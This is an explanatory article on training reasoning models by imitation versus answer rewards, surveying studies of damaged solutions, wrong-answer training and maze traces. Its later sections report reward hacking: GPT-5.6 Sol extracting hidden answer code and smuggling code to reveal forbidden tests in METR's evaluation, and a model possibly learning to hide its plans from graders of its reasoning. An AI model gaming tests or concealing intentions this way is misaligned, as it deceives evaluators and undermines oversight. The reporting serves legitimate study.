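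Both kinds of reward allow the student's own method, but they differ on the last attempt, in which two mistakes cancel out. Step rewards discourage this attempt more than any other, while answer rewards encourage it as much as they encourage the two correct solutions.

A model also learns nothing from answer rewards when all its attempts at a problem fail, because no attempt scores above the average. DeepSeek's models made 16 attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, a model with a 1% chance of success on each would get at least one right answer only about 15% of the time.

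Only token-level training is imitation in the strict sense. Answer-level training matches a target, and there may be no demonstrator, although it resembles imitation with k = 1 and a measure d that compares only the answers. For example, a programmer can write tests for a program that nobody has written yet. The children who saw a finished tower knew what someone had built, whereas a model trained this way gets only a score after each attempt. Step rewards don't require a demonstrator either, since the grader judges whether a step is sound, not whether a teacher took it.

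### Damaging the teacher's solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged worked solutions in different ways to find out what students learn from them. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7% after token-level training on 17,000 long solutions produced by DeepSeek-R1. These solutions included checks, false starts and changes of approach. In another test, training on short, tidy solutions lowered the score to 13.3%.

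For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used 4,618 correct maths solutions from a different teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the solutions in several ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. To damage the content, they replaced digits at random, removed phrases such as "wait", or used solutions that ended in a wrong answer. To damage the structure, they deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other solutions. They made these structural changes only to the reasoning, not to the write-up that followed it.

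| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | Average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| All "wait" phrases removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
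| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7% | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| All steps replaced | 10.0% | 44.5% |

The original gives the untrained student's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than the content of its steps. Responses from students trained on damaged solutions support this. After training on shuffled solutions, over 92% of the student's responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, its responses sometimes included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". These students reproduced the phrases of careful reasoning without the organization that makes them useful. The better students resemble Byrne and Russon's gorillas, which go through the same stages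 of a task but don't all use the same grips.

The contrast between damaging structure and damaging content is less sharp than the conclusion suggests. Training on undamaged solutions raised the average by about 12 points, and wrong answers removed 3 of those points, about a quarter of the gain. The scores are also noisy, since removing a fifth of the "wait" phrases gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them. Shuffling or deleting a third of the steps also gave 62.3%, so mild damage to the structure was no worse than damage to the content.

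The random digits may also have left more of the content intact than it seems. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and a tenth of the replacements happen to be correct. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will usually be correct. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the frequencies no longer indicate which is correct, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%.

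Shuffling, however, damages content as well as order. If "60 + 42 = 102" comes before "7 × 6 = 42", the student has to predict 42 before the solution has calculated it. Training on many such solutions may teach it to write results without calculating them. The experiment shows that students need steps that follow from one another, but it can't fully separate the effect of the steps' order from the effect of their content.

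### Solutions that end in the wrong answer

Yu and colleagues tested on a larger scale how much correct answers matter. They had one model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then trained student models from several families on one set or the other. On maths tests, students trained only on solutions with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on solutions with right answers, and improved 94.7% as much. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups differed by about one percentage point on average.

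A student with 4 billion parameters improved by 21.5 points on the problems whose wrong solutions it had studied, compared with 23.3 points for a student that had studied right ones. The students therefore did not simply memorize the mistakes. Training on many solutions to 500 problems worked about as well as training on a few solutions to each of 16,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learn how to organize knowledge they already have.

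However, a solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps, as the third attempt at 17 × 6 does. In *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), students often learned more from another model's solutions, even those with wrong answers, than from correct solutions written by people. The paper offers the sound steps as one explanation and adds a second, that students learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. Students also learned more from the human solutions when a model had paraphrased them.

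Correct answers mattered much more in Countdown, a game of combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. Student models that could hardly play it beforehand solved between 16% and 21% of the puzzles after training on wrong solutions, and between 34% and 38% after training on correct ones. Perhaps a model that can already use most of the necessary methods needs only an example of how to organize them, while one that can't has to learn from the steps themselves.

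The answer in a training example also has to fit the reasoning. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) reports that performance on questions about industrial equipment fell by 13.3% to 21.4% when the training examples paired reasoning with wrong answers that didn't follow from it.

Engineers can also make token-level training less strict. Yu and colleagues compared the usual loss, −log p, with a loss of −p, where p is the probability the student gives the teacher's token. When p is 20%, a small increase in p reduces the usual loss five times as much as the −p loss. The −p loss therefore puts less pressure on the student to copy tokens it would rarely write. The −p loss worked better on simple solutions, and the usual loss on long, complex ones.

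### Reasoning about a different maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained some models on reasoning that belonged to a different problem. They trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze and a correct path. For some models, each example also included a trace, which recorded every square that a standard search algorithm called A\* had considered. For others, each maze kept its own correct path but came with the trace of another maze.

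| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Path only | Correct trace | Swapped trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Branching, without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Branching, without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | Not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | Not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

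The students trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did as well as the other students or better. This fits the finding that order matters more than content, since the steps within each swapped trace still follow from one another. But it is hard to say that these students copied the stages of solving the maze, because their traces didn't lead to the path.

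Writing extra tokens may help a model for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation, which need not match what the tokens mean in English. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize consistency. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. A faulty trace may also lead to a wrong answer if the student model has learned to rely on its traces. Students trained on correct traces of branching mazes wrote malformed traces in 36% of all their tests, compared with 10% for students trained on swapped traces.

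Li and colleagues' student model was pretrained on a huge amount of text, so a test with a pretrained model is more relevant to their result. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 branching mazes. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 78.2% after paths alone and 76.6% after swapped traces. It did worse after training on swapped traces than on paths alone for four of the five kinds of maze. Its earlier training may have included similar mazes, but this is evidence against assuming that meaningless reasoning also helps pretrained models.

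### Learning from a teacher or from practice

DeepSeek-AI compared token-level training with answer-level training on two 32-billion-parameter models from the same family. For answer-level training, it gave one model maths, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 training steps and rewarded its results. For token-level training, it trained the other on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, with no reward-based training. The last row gives the scores of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher.

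| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with answer rewards | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Student trained on solutions | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Copying the teacher's solutions clearly worked better than practising alone. But the comparison doesn't include the resources used to train the teacher, a much larger model that had also practised with answer rewards. An earlier version of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to copy during its reasoning training. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches.

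Rewards for correct answers produced the methods that smaller students later copied. A smaller student may rarely find such methods by itself, which leaves little for the rewards to reinforce. In DeepSeek-AI's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress when trained with these rewards. A later 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in maths did improve, so size was not the only factor.

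### Right answers by unwanted routes

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't constrain the method, so training can reinforce unwanted methods. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution, making the text hard to read. For the next version, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly.

The mazes are a more controlled example because a program could check every step. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a student on correct traces of mazes with randomly placed walls, then trained it further with rewards for correct paths. Its success rate on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its successful attempts with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A student trained on branching mazes also solved more of them after the further training, but its traces remained about 98% valid. Rewarding answers can therefore lead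 a student to depart from the method it was taught, but doesn't always do so.

The problem is more serious when the check has a gap. If the only test of a multiplication program were 17 × 6, a program that always prints 102 would earn the full reward. More tests make this trick harder, but a model that can find the tests can write a program to fit them.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such behaviour in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. METR counts this and any other use of bugs or forbidden strategies to get a better score as cheating. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

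METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
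| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. The figures show how much a score can depend on whether the scoring takes the method into account. They are not evidence that rewarding the model for its answers caused the cheating, because METR did not trace the cheating to the model's training and says the wording of the instructions can also affect it.

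### What checking the steps costs

Step rewards could discourage such shortcuts, and researchers compared them with answer rewards in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now several generations old. DeepSeek-AI later tried step rewards and gave them up. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct. People can't check enough steps by hand, and a model that checks them makes mistakes, so the student can earn more reward by writing steps that look right to the grader than by reasoning well.

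This could also hide the behaviour that the steps were supposed to reveal. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. If a grader penalized GPT-5.6 Sol for writing that it planned to extract the expected answer, the model might learn to leave out the plan and extract the answer anyway.

Matching a teacher's steps can also limit the student to the teacher's methods. In the 17 × 6 example, token-level training penalized a sound solution because it began with 20 instead of 10. Step rewards would accept that solution only if the grader recognized the method. DeepSeek-AI argues that copying human solutions limits a model in the same way and prevents it from finding better methods. In its own comparison, the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored below its teacher on all four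 tests, but this is weak evidence for such a limit because the student was also much smaller and did not practise afterwards.

Some newer methods let the student work out its own solution and still give it feedback on every token. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes one such method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Like DAgger with robots, this guides the student in situations it gets into itself. But the teacher's probabilities may favor wrong steps, and the method doesn't check them against the correct answer.

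Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use the answer check to adjust the teacher's feedback, so how far the student moves towards the teacher's preferences depends on how well those preferences agree with the check. In tests with two teacher-student pairs and eight sets of maths problems, this method worked better than ordinary on-policy distillation, and the students learned faster. It still needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easier to provide for a maths problem than for an essay.
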